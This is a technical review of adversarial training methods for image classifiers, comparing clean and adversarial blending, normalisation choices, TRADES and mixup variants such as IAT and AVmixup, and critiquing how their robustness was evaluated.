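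The main weakness of this experiment is that the same one-step attack produced both the training and the test examples. With 16 adversarial images, accuracy was higher at 8/255 than at 2/255, which suggests the attack is an unreliable test, since an attacker with the larger budget can still make any of the smaller changes. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a multi-step version of the attack on a network trained with the one-step version. At 8/255, that network's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. The sweep therefore shows how the proportion of adversarial examples affects resistance to one weak attack, but provides little evidence about robust accuracy in general.

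Later work calls this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training with a one-step attack, accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined a network that had failed this way after training at 8/255. Its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so a test at a single budget could have missed the problem. Kurakin and colleagues had similarly noticed that training at one fixed budget gave robustness only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image.

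The proportion can also change during training. Kurakin and colleagues used only clean images for the first 10,000 steps. Waiting longer to add adversarial examples, up to 40,000 steps, changed final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points but lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points.

### Removing the clean images or separating them

Xie and Yuille used much stronger attacks. They trained a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, using 30 steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and tested it with 2,000 steps. Their baseline, which paired every adversarial image with its clean original and weighted the two losses equally, had 20.9% robust accuracy. They then removed the clean images in stages while keeping all the adversarial ones. Robust accuracy was highest, at 39.2%, when no clean images were left.

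They suspected batch normalisation, because they thought clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions that one set of statistics can't describe. To test this, they kept all the clean images but gave each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers, as AdvProp had done to improve clean accuracy. Robust accuracy recovered to 38.3% when they used the adversarial layers. Group normalisation, which calculates its statistics within each image instead of across the batch, gave 39.0%.

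The harm from clean images also depended on the strength of the training attack:

| PGD steps in training | Adversarial images only | Both kinds, shared layers | Both kinds, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

With shared layers, adding clean images lowered the score by 18.3 points when the training attack had 30 steps and by 35.9 points when it had five. The effect of blending therefore depends on the strength of the training attack, and shortening that attack to save computation could make a blended baseline look far worse than it needs to.

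Blending does not always cause a large loss in robustness. When Xie and Yuille lowered the perturbation budget to 8/255, the network with shared layers withstood strong attacks even though its training included clean images. They also cite earlier work in which blending produced robust models on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10.

### Statistics, or a few separate parameters?

Giving clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation layers duplicates both the batch statistics and the learned scales and offsets. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) tested these two parts separately, using a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

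| Type of normalisation | Robust accuracy, shared scales and offsets | Robust accuracy, separate scales and offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, with shared statistics | Close to zero | About the same as fully separate layers |
| Layer | Close to zero | About the same as fully separate layers |
| Group | Close to zero | About the same as fully separate layers |

Fully separate batch normalisation layers gave just over 34%. Layer and group normalisation both calculate their statistics within each image. If mixed batch statistics were the main problem, both should have worked without separate parameters, but neither did. Separate scales and offsets were enough even when clean and adversarial images shared batch statistics. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, also found that separating the scales and offsets matters more than separating the statistics,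 and that the gap between clean and adversarial images isn't very large.

Rebuffi and colleagues then tried a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches along with one extra learned vector, the classification token. They gave the network one classification token for clean images and another for adversarial ones. The second token added 768 parameters to the network's 86 million.

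| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, tested with the clean token | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both, tested with the adversarial token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Without the extra token, blending produced no robustness. A few input-specific parameters apparently let the rest of the network handle both clean and adversarial images. An earlier experiment by Xie and Yuille fits this explanation. When they took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean ones, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. Retraining the normalisation layers of a clean-trained network on adversarial images, however, left its robust accuracy at 0%.

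Group normalisation gave 39.0% robust accuracy for Xie and Yuille but almost none for Rebuffi and colleagues, who attribute the difference to their stronger attack. Their attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, not just a randomly chosen one. But they also describe training with only two PGD steps, whereas Xie and Yuille used 30. When Xie and Yuille cut their training attack to five steps, their blended network lost all its robustness. Training the shared network with a 30-step attack would help show which explanation is right.

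In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a residual network that standardises its weights instead of using batch normalisation, with w = 0.5 and a budget of 8/255. Compared with an ordinary 50-layer network trained on the same blend, clean accuracy rose most, from 59.28% to 74.06%. Robust accuracy rose from 13.57% to 22.45% under PGD, but only from 6.23% to 9.36% under a shortened version of AutoAttack. They did not try other values of w, and their network differs from the baseline in more than the missing batch normalisation layers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that mixed statistics caused the baseline's lower accuracy.

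Separate layers can help on CIFAR-10 too. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) combined clean and adversarial losses with a penalty on the difference between the network's internal representations of each image's clean and adversarial versions. For a wide residual network, separate layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.17% to 47.31% and clean accuracy from 86.25% to 87.13%.

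Waseda and colleagues also tested all four combinations of shared or separate layers, with and without a "stop-gradient", which prevents the penalty from pulling the clean representation towards the adversarial one. On a small residual network, the stop-gradient lowered robust accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21% with shared layers but raised it from 47.96% to 49.30% with separate ones. The difference between these effects, or interaction, was +2.6 points. On the wide network it was only −0.2, so an interaction found on one network may not hold on another.

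### Which layers to use at test time

A network with separate parameters for clean and adversarial images has to use one set or the other on each test image, and nobody can reliably tell whether an attacker has altered the image. The transformer in the table above has 83.56% clean accuracy with one token and 49.87% robust accuracy with the other. Quoting these two figures together makes the model look better than any version a user could deploy.

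One solution is to use the adversarial parameters for every image, as Waseda and colleagues do. For Xie and Yuille's network with separate layers, this gave 64.4% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy, against 62.3% and 39.2% for training on adversarial images only. Keeping the clean images raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robust accuracy by about one. For the transformer, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.3.

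Another solution is to average the two sets of parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues found that changing the proportions in this average moves the model smoothly between high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Averaging the parameters of two separately trained networks did not work.

Wang and colleagues used a similar average to make a fairer comparison for their own method, a network without batch normalisation. They compared it with a 26-layer network that had separate batch normalisation layers, varying the weight on the adversarial set from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0, the 26-layer network had 69.71% clean accuracy and no robustness. With a weight of 0.9, it had 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% robust accuracy under one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. The network without batch normalisation had 70.13% clean accuracy and 6.34% robust accuracy, so it matched the robustness of the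 0.9 setting with 13 points more clean accuracy. Because the comparison covers a range of weights, it is much better evidence than a comparison with a single baseline.

### TRADES

TRADES also trains on both kinds of image, but uses the correct label only for the clean one. Its loss is

L(x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives the classes for the clean image, and p(x′) is the set for an altered version within the budget. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart they are:

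KL(p ‖ q) = sum over classes of pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two predictions are identical. The weight β, which the developers of TRADES wrote as 1/λ, is often 6.

If a model in a two-class problem gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the adversarial one, the clean loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. With β = 6, the total loss is about 1.46, and the divergence term accounts for more than 90% of it.

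TRADES reduces to ordinary training when β is 0, but with a very large β it differs from a blended loss that puts all its weight on adversarial examples. That blended loss still rewards correct answers, while TRADES mostly rewards consistency, which a model could achieve perfectly by giving every image the same prediction. Changing β therefore gives a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than changing the blend does.

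TRADES isn't always better than blending. In the ImageNet tests by Wang and colleagues on the 50-layer network, TRADES with β = 1 had clean accuracy about ten points lower than the blended loss with w = 0.5 (49.25% against 59.28%), and robust accuracy less than half a point higher (6.66% against 6.23%).

### Recent evidence on the proportion

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built a network that takes the attack budget as an extra input and rescales its internal features accordingly. During training, they drew each example's budget from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, where 0 means a clean image. They then varied how often they drew 0. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with 20-step PGD as the attack:

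| Share of clean examples | Small network, clean | Small network, 8/255 | Wide network, clean | Wide network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

On the wide network, going from 20% to 50% clean examples raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered robustness by 4.6 points. On the small network, both figures rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised clean accuracy by three to four points and changed robustness by less than one point. The best proportion evidently depends on the network and the data, and *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports a different optimum, 80% clean, for a small language model. The clean and robust columns here also come from different settings of the network, because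 Hou and Liu gave it the true budget in each test.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, found that including clean examples in training improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. They trained Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights, on MNIST digits, using an attack that took one step and then added random noise. Training only on attacked images gave 84% accuracy on clean images and 58% under PGD. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images gave 96% and 67%.

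This is the opposite of Xie and Yuille's result. The models trained only on attacked images may have learned the task badly, since 84% is low accuracy on clean MNIST images.

The equal mix of clean and adversarial images doesn't explain the whole gain, because Arce and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training baseline also used one and reached only 87% clean accuracy and 14% accuracy under PGD. They credit the difference to the randomness in their training attack. Their comparison includes random attacks with and without clean images, but ordinary attacks only with clean images, so it can't show whether the benefit of clean images depends on the randomness.

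### The trade-off curve as a control

Because the best proportion varies so much, comparing a new method with a single blended baseline is a weak test. A better control is to train the baseline with several values of w between 0 and 1, keeping the other settings fixed, and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for each. The new method is an improvement only if its robust accuracy is higher than the baseline can reach at the same clean accuracy.

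Testing a baseline only at the common setting of w = 0.5 isn't enough. In Rebuffi and colleagues' sweep, changing w from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 83.56% to 83.76% with the clean token, and its robust accuracy from 49.87% to 52.19% with the adversarial token. If a new method used w = 0.4 and its baseline used 0.5, those 2.3 points of robustness could be mistaken for an effect of the method.

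A sweep produces only a few points, but it is reasonable to join neighbouring points with straight lines, because a developer can reach any point on such a line by choosing at random between the two models for each image. Clean accuracy is then the weighted average of the two models' clean accuracies. Robust accuracy is at least the weighted average of their robust accuracies, because the attacker has to fool both models with the same change.

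The same test works with other settings that trade clean accuracy for robustness, such as the training budget. Hou and Liu published such a sweep for pure adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the small network. Both robust columns show accuracy under attacks at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained at 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Baseline trained at 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
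| Baseline trained at 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 17.95% |
| Baseline trained at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| Baseline trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| New network, always told 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

Telling the new network to expect 8/255 every time makes it a single model that a user could deploy. Its clean accuracy of 87.44% lies between the last two baselines, 76% of the way from 84.07% to 88.51%. At that point on the line between them, robust accuracy is

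PGD: 43.10 − 0.76 × (43.10 − 36.57) = 38.1%

AutoAttack: 31.29 − 0.76 × (31.29 − 26.78) = 27.9%

The new network is 7 points above the curve under PGD but 2.6 points below it under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu write that their method matches or beats the best baseline under all three attacks they tried, but at 8/255 it does worse than the baseline under AutoAttack. On the wide network, its robust accuracy at that budget is 24.47%, compared with 37.51% for the baseline.

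TRADES falls below the PGD curve at both settings Hou and Liu tried. One setting gave 81.92% clean and 41.50% robust accuracy, and the baseline trained at 8/255 beats it on both. The other gave 91.49% clean and 3.31% robust accuracy, while the curve shows about 27% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. NuAT, another method they compared, had 80.23% clean accuracy and 46.18% accuracy under PGD, which is beyond the end of the curve. Comparing NuAT with the curve would require a baseline trained at a larger budget, perhaps 10/255 or 12/255.

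The curve depends on how well the models behind it were trained. Hou and Liu used a weight decay of 0.00002, far below the 0.0005 that worked best for Pang and colleagues, and trained for 200 passes through the data. Waseda and colleagues used 0.0005 and 100 passes, and a similar small network trained with their starting recipe reached 82.93% clean accuracy and 46.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was about 15 points higher than that of Hou and Liu's best baseline, and its clean accuracy was about one point lower. The recipes differ in other ways too, but a new method could easily beat Hou and Liu's curve and still fall well short of what existing methods achieve.

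## Mixup applied to adversarial examples

In *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019), Lamb, Verma and colleagues added mixup to a blend of clean and adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the clean error of a wide residual network and left its accuracy under 20-step PGD unchanged. In later tests with AutoAttack, the method was less robust than the same blend without mixup.

### How Interpolated Adversarial Training works

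Each training step of Interpolated Adversarial Training (IAT) has four parts:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and their labels, and calculate the loss on the mixtures.
2. Run PGD on the original, unmixed images to make an adversarial version of each.
3. Mix pairs of these adversarial images and their labels, and calculate the loss on those mixtures.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

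This is the blended loss with w = 0.5 and mixup applied to each half. It mixes pairs of different images, whereas AVmixup mixes an image with its own adversarial version. Lamb and colleagues used seven PGD steps, perturbations of up to 8/255 and α = 1. They also tested a version with Manifold Mixup.

Lamb and colleagues state that their adversarial training baseline, like IAT, uses both clean and adversarial images, so the two methods differ only in mixup. If the baseline had used only adversarial images, any difference in results could have come from either mixup or the clean images.

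### The four-cell comparison

Their CIFAR-10 results for the wide network include all four combinations. They published error rates, which the table converts to accuracies.

| Test | Neither | Mixup only | Blended adversarial training | Both (IAT) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.57% | 96.75% | 87.68% | 93.55% | +4.69 |
| FGSM | 43.08% | 67.37% | 58.13% | 66.17% | −16.25 |
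| 7-step PGD | 0.17% | 7.25% | 49.03% | 50.12% | −5.99 |
| 20-step PGD | 0.00% | 0.73% | 45.13% | 45.11% | −0.75 |

Mixup raises clean accuracy by 1.18 points without adversarial training and by 5.87 points with it. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.89 points without mixup but by only 3.20 points with it. Since the baseline already includes clean images, this gain can be attributed to mixup.

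Mixup does not explain the robustness gains from adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD, adding mixup to adversarial training lowers accuracy by 0.02 points, which is far less than the reported uncertainty of 1.37 points for interpolated adversarial training (IAT). An evaluation using only FGSM would have suggested otherwise, because mixup alone scores higher than IAT under that attack.

Lamb and colleagues did not vary w, so their data don't show whether a different blend could have matched IAT's clean accuracy of 93.55%. They cover only the blended baseline and ordinary training. Choosing at random between those two models for each image could reach the same clean accuracy, but with a robust accuracy of about 11.6% under 20-step PGD, far below IAT's 45.11%. A baseline trained with w = 0.7 or 0.8 could also be much more robust than this random mix, so the size of IAT's advantage remains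 unknown.

### Other networks, attacks and budgets

Lamb and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 18-layer residual network and on SVHN. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from adding mixup to blended adversarial training.

| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | +5.87 | +8.04 | +1.09 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | +4.00 | +7.85 | +2.33 | −0.62 |
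| SVHN, wide | +2.67 | +7.02 | +1.23 | −4.93 |
| SVHN, 18-layer | +1.64 | +3.21 | −0.69 | −0.22 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row. The apparent gain in robustness is large under FGSM, small under seven steps of PGD and disappears after 20. The loss of 4.93 points on SVHN is much larger than the others. Manifold Mixup gained 0.68 points on the same network, but on CIFAR-10 it lost 0.31 points on the wide network and 0.80 on the smaller one.

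The effect also depends on the attack budget. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the 18-layer network under 20-step PGD:

| Attack budget | Blended adversarial training | IAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.88% | 89.88% | +4.00 |
| 1/255 | 78.56% | 82.10% | +3.54 |
| 2/255 | 71.46% | 74.43% | +2.97 |
| 5/255 | 56.32% | 54.97% | −1.35 |
| 8/255 | 39.00% | 38.38% | −0.62 |
| 10/255 | 25.34% | 21.51% | −3.83 |
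| 15/255 | 7.57% | 6.27% | −1.30 |

IAT is four points more accurate on clean images, but it loses that lead at a perturbation size somewhere between 2/255 and 5/255. It helps against very small perturbations mainly because it misclassifies fewer clean images. It does worse against larger ones, so it seems to trade some robustness for clean accuracy.

### Checks for gradient masking

Lamb and colleagues checked for several signs of gradient masking. PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM, and attacks that used the model's own gradients were stronger than attacks transferred from another model. With a budget of 50/255, PGD fooled the model on every image. At 5/255, PGD gave almost the same results with 100 steps as with 1,000.

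These checks rule out severe masking, but the last one shows that a short attack overstated the mixup model's robustness. IAT was 1.06 points more accurate than the baseline with five attack steps but 1.73 points less accurate with 1,000, because the mixup model took more steps to attack.

The most important omission is AutoAttack, which came out the year after IAT and was still missing from a 2021 revision of the paper. Lamb and colleagues also didn't run any gradient-free attacks. More PGD steps can't make up for this if PGD is maximizing the wrong loss.

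### Later results with AutoAttack

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, compared IAT with both pure and blended adversarial training. Their blended baseline gives the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, so it matches IAT without mixup. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer | Pure adversarial | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
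| 18-layer | Blended | 87.84% | 44.51% | 40.06% |
| 18-layer | IAT | 84.60% | 40.83% | 35.13% |
| Wide | Pure adversarial | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| Wide | Blended | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
| Wide | IAT | 87.93% | 50.55% | 43.80% |

The blended baseline beats IAT on both networks in clean accuracy and under AutoAttack, but on the wide network IAT appears more robust under PGD. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 would not have revealed that it overstates IAT's robustness, since IAT's accuracy was still 50.72% with 100 steps. AutoAttack's targeted PGD, which uses a different loss and aims at specific wrong classes, alone lowered that accuracy to 43.84%. IAT's gradients were therefore still useful to an attacker, but ordinary PGD did not make the best use of them.

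*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to both networks on CIFAR-100. IAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.6 to 4.9 points lower than the blended baseline's in all four comparisons, and its clean accuracy was lower too. The two papers come from the same research group and report robust accuracies for the 18-layer network that are identical to two decimal places, so this is not an independent replication. In the newer paper, IAT did better than the baseline in three of the four comparisons when AutoAttack limited the overall (L2) size of the change to 128/255.

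The two sets of experiments gave different results for clean accuracy, and differences in training may explain why. Wang and Wang used a weight decay of 0.0035 for the 18-layer network, seven times the 0.0005 that worked best for Pang and colleagues. In ordinary training, mixup helped less when weight decay was higher, so the higher value may have hurt IAT. Wang and Wang also used the test data to choose checkpoints. Their IAT model had 84.60% clean accuracy, more than five points lower than the model Lamb and colleagues trained with the same type of network.

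The original comparison may instead have favoured mixup. Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and do not mention early stopping, so robust overfitting could have weakened their baseline. Wang and Wang's blended 18-layer network beat that baseline on both clean accuracy (87.84% against 85.88%) and accuracy under 20-step PGD (44.51% against 39.00%). In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) found that models trained with mixup were less prone to overfitting, and trained them for 100 passes instead of 80. A comparison made at the end of a long run would therefore favour mixup.

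Blending could also explain IAT's effects in another comparison. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) compares IAT with standard PGD training on CIFAR-10. IAT had 2.3 points more clean accuracy (86.45% against 84.15%) and 3.4 points less accuracy under AutoAttack (41.27% against 44.71%). In Wang and Wang's table, blending without mixup had similar effects on the same type of network, raising clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowering accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.3.

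Together, the AutoAttack results are strong evidence that IAT does not improve robustness at 8/255 and probably reduces it. It is unclear whether a well-tuned version keeps the large gain in clean accuracy, because none of these papers reports AutoAttack results for a model as accurate as the original ones.

### The theoretical argument for IAT

Lamb and colleagues extended the earlier theory of mixup by expanding the loss around each adversarial image x̂ᵢ instead of the clean one. Under similar assumptions, they showed that the mixup loss on adversarial images is approximately at least

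average of max over ‖δ′‖ ≤ rᵢ of L(x̂ᵢ + δ′, yᵢ)

rᵢ = E[s] · c · |cos θᵢ|

Here δ′ is a perturbation added to the one PGD found, and c is a lower bound on the norm of the adversarial images. E[s] is the same as before, and θᵢ is now the angle between the adversarial image and the gradient at that image. Lamb and colleagues conclude that mixup approximately preserves the effect of adversarial training and may increase it.

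This argument has the same limits as the earlier one. The bound is also loose, because the mixup loss can't reach zero. With two equally common classes and α = 1, half the pairs have different labels, and the lowest possible average loss over all pairs is 0.25. Each misclassified image adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total adversarial loss. Even the minimum mixup loss would therefore only guarantee an error rate of at most about 36% on the perturbed training images.

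For clean accuracy, they suggest that mixup effectively enlarges the training set and makes a network discard irrelevant detail. To test the second idea, they froze each network's internal features and trained a small network on them to memorise 10,000 random labels. It reached 92.08% accuracy with features from ordinary training and 97.00% with features from adversarial training. With Manifold Mixup, the figures were 64.17% and 71.00%. Mixup seems to remove detail, but adversarial training raised the score by about as much with Manifold Mixup (6.8 points) as without it (4.9). This result does little to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy so much less when mixup is present.

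### Attacking before or after mixing

IAT attacks the images first and mixes the results. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two perturbations, the training image is

λ(x₁ + δ₁) + (1 − λ)(x₂ + δ₂) = [λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂] + [λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂]

The second bracket is the perturbation of the mixture. It stays within the budget but isn't the worst one allowed, because PGD computed δ₁ and δ₂ to raise the loss on the original images.

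The mixed perturbation is also usually smaller than the two it combines. Suppose PGD changes every value by the full 8 levels and λ = 0.7. Where both perturbations change a value in the same direction, the mixture also changes it by 8 levels. Where they change it in opposite directions, the mixture changes it by 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 levels. If they agree half the time, the average change is 5.6 levels. The average over all λ from 0 to 1 is 6 levels, or three quarters of the budget.

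The adversarial half of IAT therefore uses weaker examples than the baseline does. Weaker training attacks can raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy without any mixup, as Pang and colleagues found when they stopped the attack early. Part of IAT's effect could come from these weaker examples. A useful control would be the blended baseline trained at about 6/255 and tested at 8/255.

The alternative is to mix the images first and then attack the mixture, using the mixed label. The perturbation is then at full strength and aimed at the image the network will train on. Two studies compared both orders on CIFAR-10 without the clean half of IAT. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), a study of which spatial frequencies robust models rely on, used a 20-layer residual network, and Bunk and colleagues used an 18-layer one.

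| Training | Huang, clean | Huang, 20-step PGD | Bunk, clean | Bunk, 20-step PGD | Bunk, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 74.91% | 42.13% | 83.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Attack, then mix | 73.98% | 39.87% | 82.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 62.66% | 40.89% | 78.5% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

In both studies, mixing first gives more robustness and less clean accuracy than attacking first, as expected from the difference in attack strength. Neither order gives higher accuracy under AutoAttack than training without mixup, though Bunk and colleagues ran a shortened form of the attack. Mixing first seems to raise accuracy under PGD by 1.9 points, but it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points.

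The 12-point fall in clean accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for mixing first is less certain. They also switched to a different loss function for mixed labels, so their mixed and unmixed models differ in more than mixup. Their results also depend on the attack. Under a 20-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses another loss, mixing first did better, with 46.29% accuracy against 40.64% without mixup.

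Whether the attack came before or after mixup made almost no difference in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training*, which uses an attack that alters both an image's pixels and the internal code of an image-generating model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.59% with the attack first and 47.58% with mixup first. The mixing was much milder, with α = 0.1 instead of 1. By the calculation above, attacking first then keeps about 94% of the perturbation's size, so applying mixup first could not improve much.

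### Optimising the perturbations and the mixture together

Bunk and colleagues also proposed a third approach, which puts mixup inside the attack. At each PGD step, they form the mixture, compute its loss, and adjust δ₁ and δ₂ to increase that loss. The attack also adjusts the mixing weight λ, within limits that keep one image dominant.

They argue that moving both endpoints lets the attack search a larger space than attacking a finished mixture, but for a fixed λ the two spaces are the same. The combined perturbation λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂ stays within the budget, and setting δ₁ = δ₂ produces every change that the simpler attack allows. The space grows only if the attack can also change λ.

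Their ablation is another four-cell comparison. It varies whether λ is adjustable and whether each image gets a separate perturbation in each mixture or the same one in all of them.

| Measure | Neither | Separate perturbations | Adjustable λ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| AutoAttack | 47.6% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 48.7% |

The effects of the individual ingredients are nearly additive, and each one slightly improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Compared with pure adversarial training without mixup, the full method gains 1.4 points under AutoAttack and loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy. On a larger network, it gains about 0.7 points and loses 1.2.

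This is the best AutoAttack result for mixup in these experiments, but it could again come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Training at a budget slightly above 8/255 should also raise robust accuracy and somewhat lower clean accuracy, and Bunk and colleagues did not include such a baseline. On CIFAR-100, they report gains of about four points under PGD but no AutoAttack results. Those gains may be overstated, because PGD exaggerated the benefit on CIFAR-10, where it showed a gain of 3.9 points.

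### M-TLAT

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, combined mixup with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. Their method, M-TLAT, mixes two images and then takes one FGSM step towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The label gives that class a small weight equal to the size of the perturbation, at most 0.025. Like IAT, M-TLAT also trains on mixed clean images.

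They tested mixup and TLAT, the adversarial part, separately on 100 ImageNet classes, using a 50-layer residual network. The robustness scores below are accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. The attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD score | Targeted PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixup only | Higher than ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
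| TLAT only | 69.4% | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Both (M-TLAT) | Slightly higher than ordinary | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Mixup raised clean accuracy and the adversarial part lowered it, so the combination's clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. All the robustness to PGD came from the adversarial part. Adding mixup reduced this robustness, and the targeted score fell from 0.74 to 0.45. TLAT's PGD score of 0.10 means it classified only about 7% of images correctly, so neither version withstands a strong attack at this budget.

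Laugros and colleagues say that mixing examples before attacking them gave better robustness than attacking first, as IAT does. Their published comparison can't confirm this, because their method, M-TLAT, also labels adversarial examples differently from IAT. They say they used FGSM for all the adversarial examples in training, so their version of IAT is probably weaker than the original, which used PGD.

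The TLAT paper does include a good control for the labels. Adversarial training with the same kind of targeted attack gave 68.3% clean accuracy with ordinary labels, 67.1% with label smoothing and 69.4% with TLAT's labels. Soft labels in general therefore don't explain TLAT's small advantage in clean accuracy, although the comparison doesn't cover robustness.

### The two missing runs

IAT applies mixup in two places, and Lamb and colleagues never tested them separately. For the wide network on CIFAR-10, they filled only two cells of this comparison:

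| | Adversarial images not mixed | Adversarial images mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images not mixed | 87.68% clean, 45.13% under PGD | Not run |
| Clean images mixed | Not run | 93.55% clean, 45.11% under PGD |

Indirect evidence suggests that the gain in clean accuracy comes from mixing the clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points in Bunk et al. and 0.9 points in Huang et al. when they mixed adversarial images without a clean half. Mixing adversarial images might still help when clean images are present, so the direct test matters.

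The run that mixes only the clean images is the more useful of the two. It would keep the adversarial examples at full strength, so it might preserve the gain in clean accuracy without the loss under AutoAttack. If it matched or beat IAT on both measures, there would be no reason to mix the adversarial examples.

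## Interpolating between an image and its own adversarial version

Adversarial Vertex Mixup (AVmixup) mixes each image with an exaggerated adversarial version of itself and softens the label. In the original experiments, it raised clean and robust accuracy, and label smoothing alone gave about 38% of the gain in robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Later experiments suggest that the gain in clean accuracy comes mainly from the interpolation. The gain in robust accuracy depends on soft labels, which can make PGD overstate robustness.

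### How AVmixup works

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, train on one new example per image:

1. Run PGD on the image x to find a perturbation δ.
2. Multiply δ by a factor γ to get a more distant point, x + γδ, which they call the adversarial vertex.
3. Pick a random point on the line from x to the vertex, with every position equally likely.
4. Mix two smoothed labels, one for each end of the line, in the same proportions.

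If u is the fraction of the distance to the vertex, the training example is

x̂ = x + uγδ

true-class weight = (1 − u) · p₀ + u · p₁

Here p₀ and p₁ are the weights of the true class at the clean image and at the vertex. The other classes share the rest equally.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used γ = 2, p₀ = 1 and p₁ = 0.1. With ten classes, a weight of 0.1 gives the true class the same share as every other class, so the label at the vertex contains no information about the image. Halfway along the line, the training image is the original adversarial example and its true class has a weight of 0.55. The other half of the training points lie beyond it, where a pixel that PGD changed by 8 brightness levels can change by up to 16. Lee and colleagues argue that PGD often stops short of the edge of the budget, so a larger factor is needed to cover all the allowed changes.

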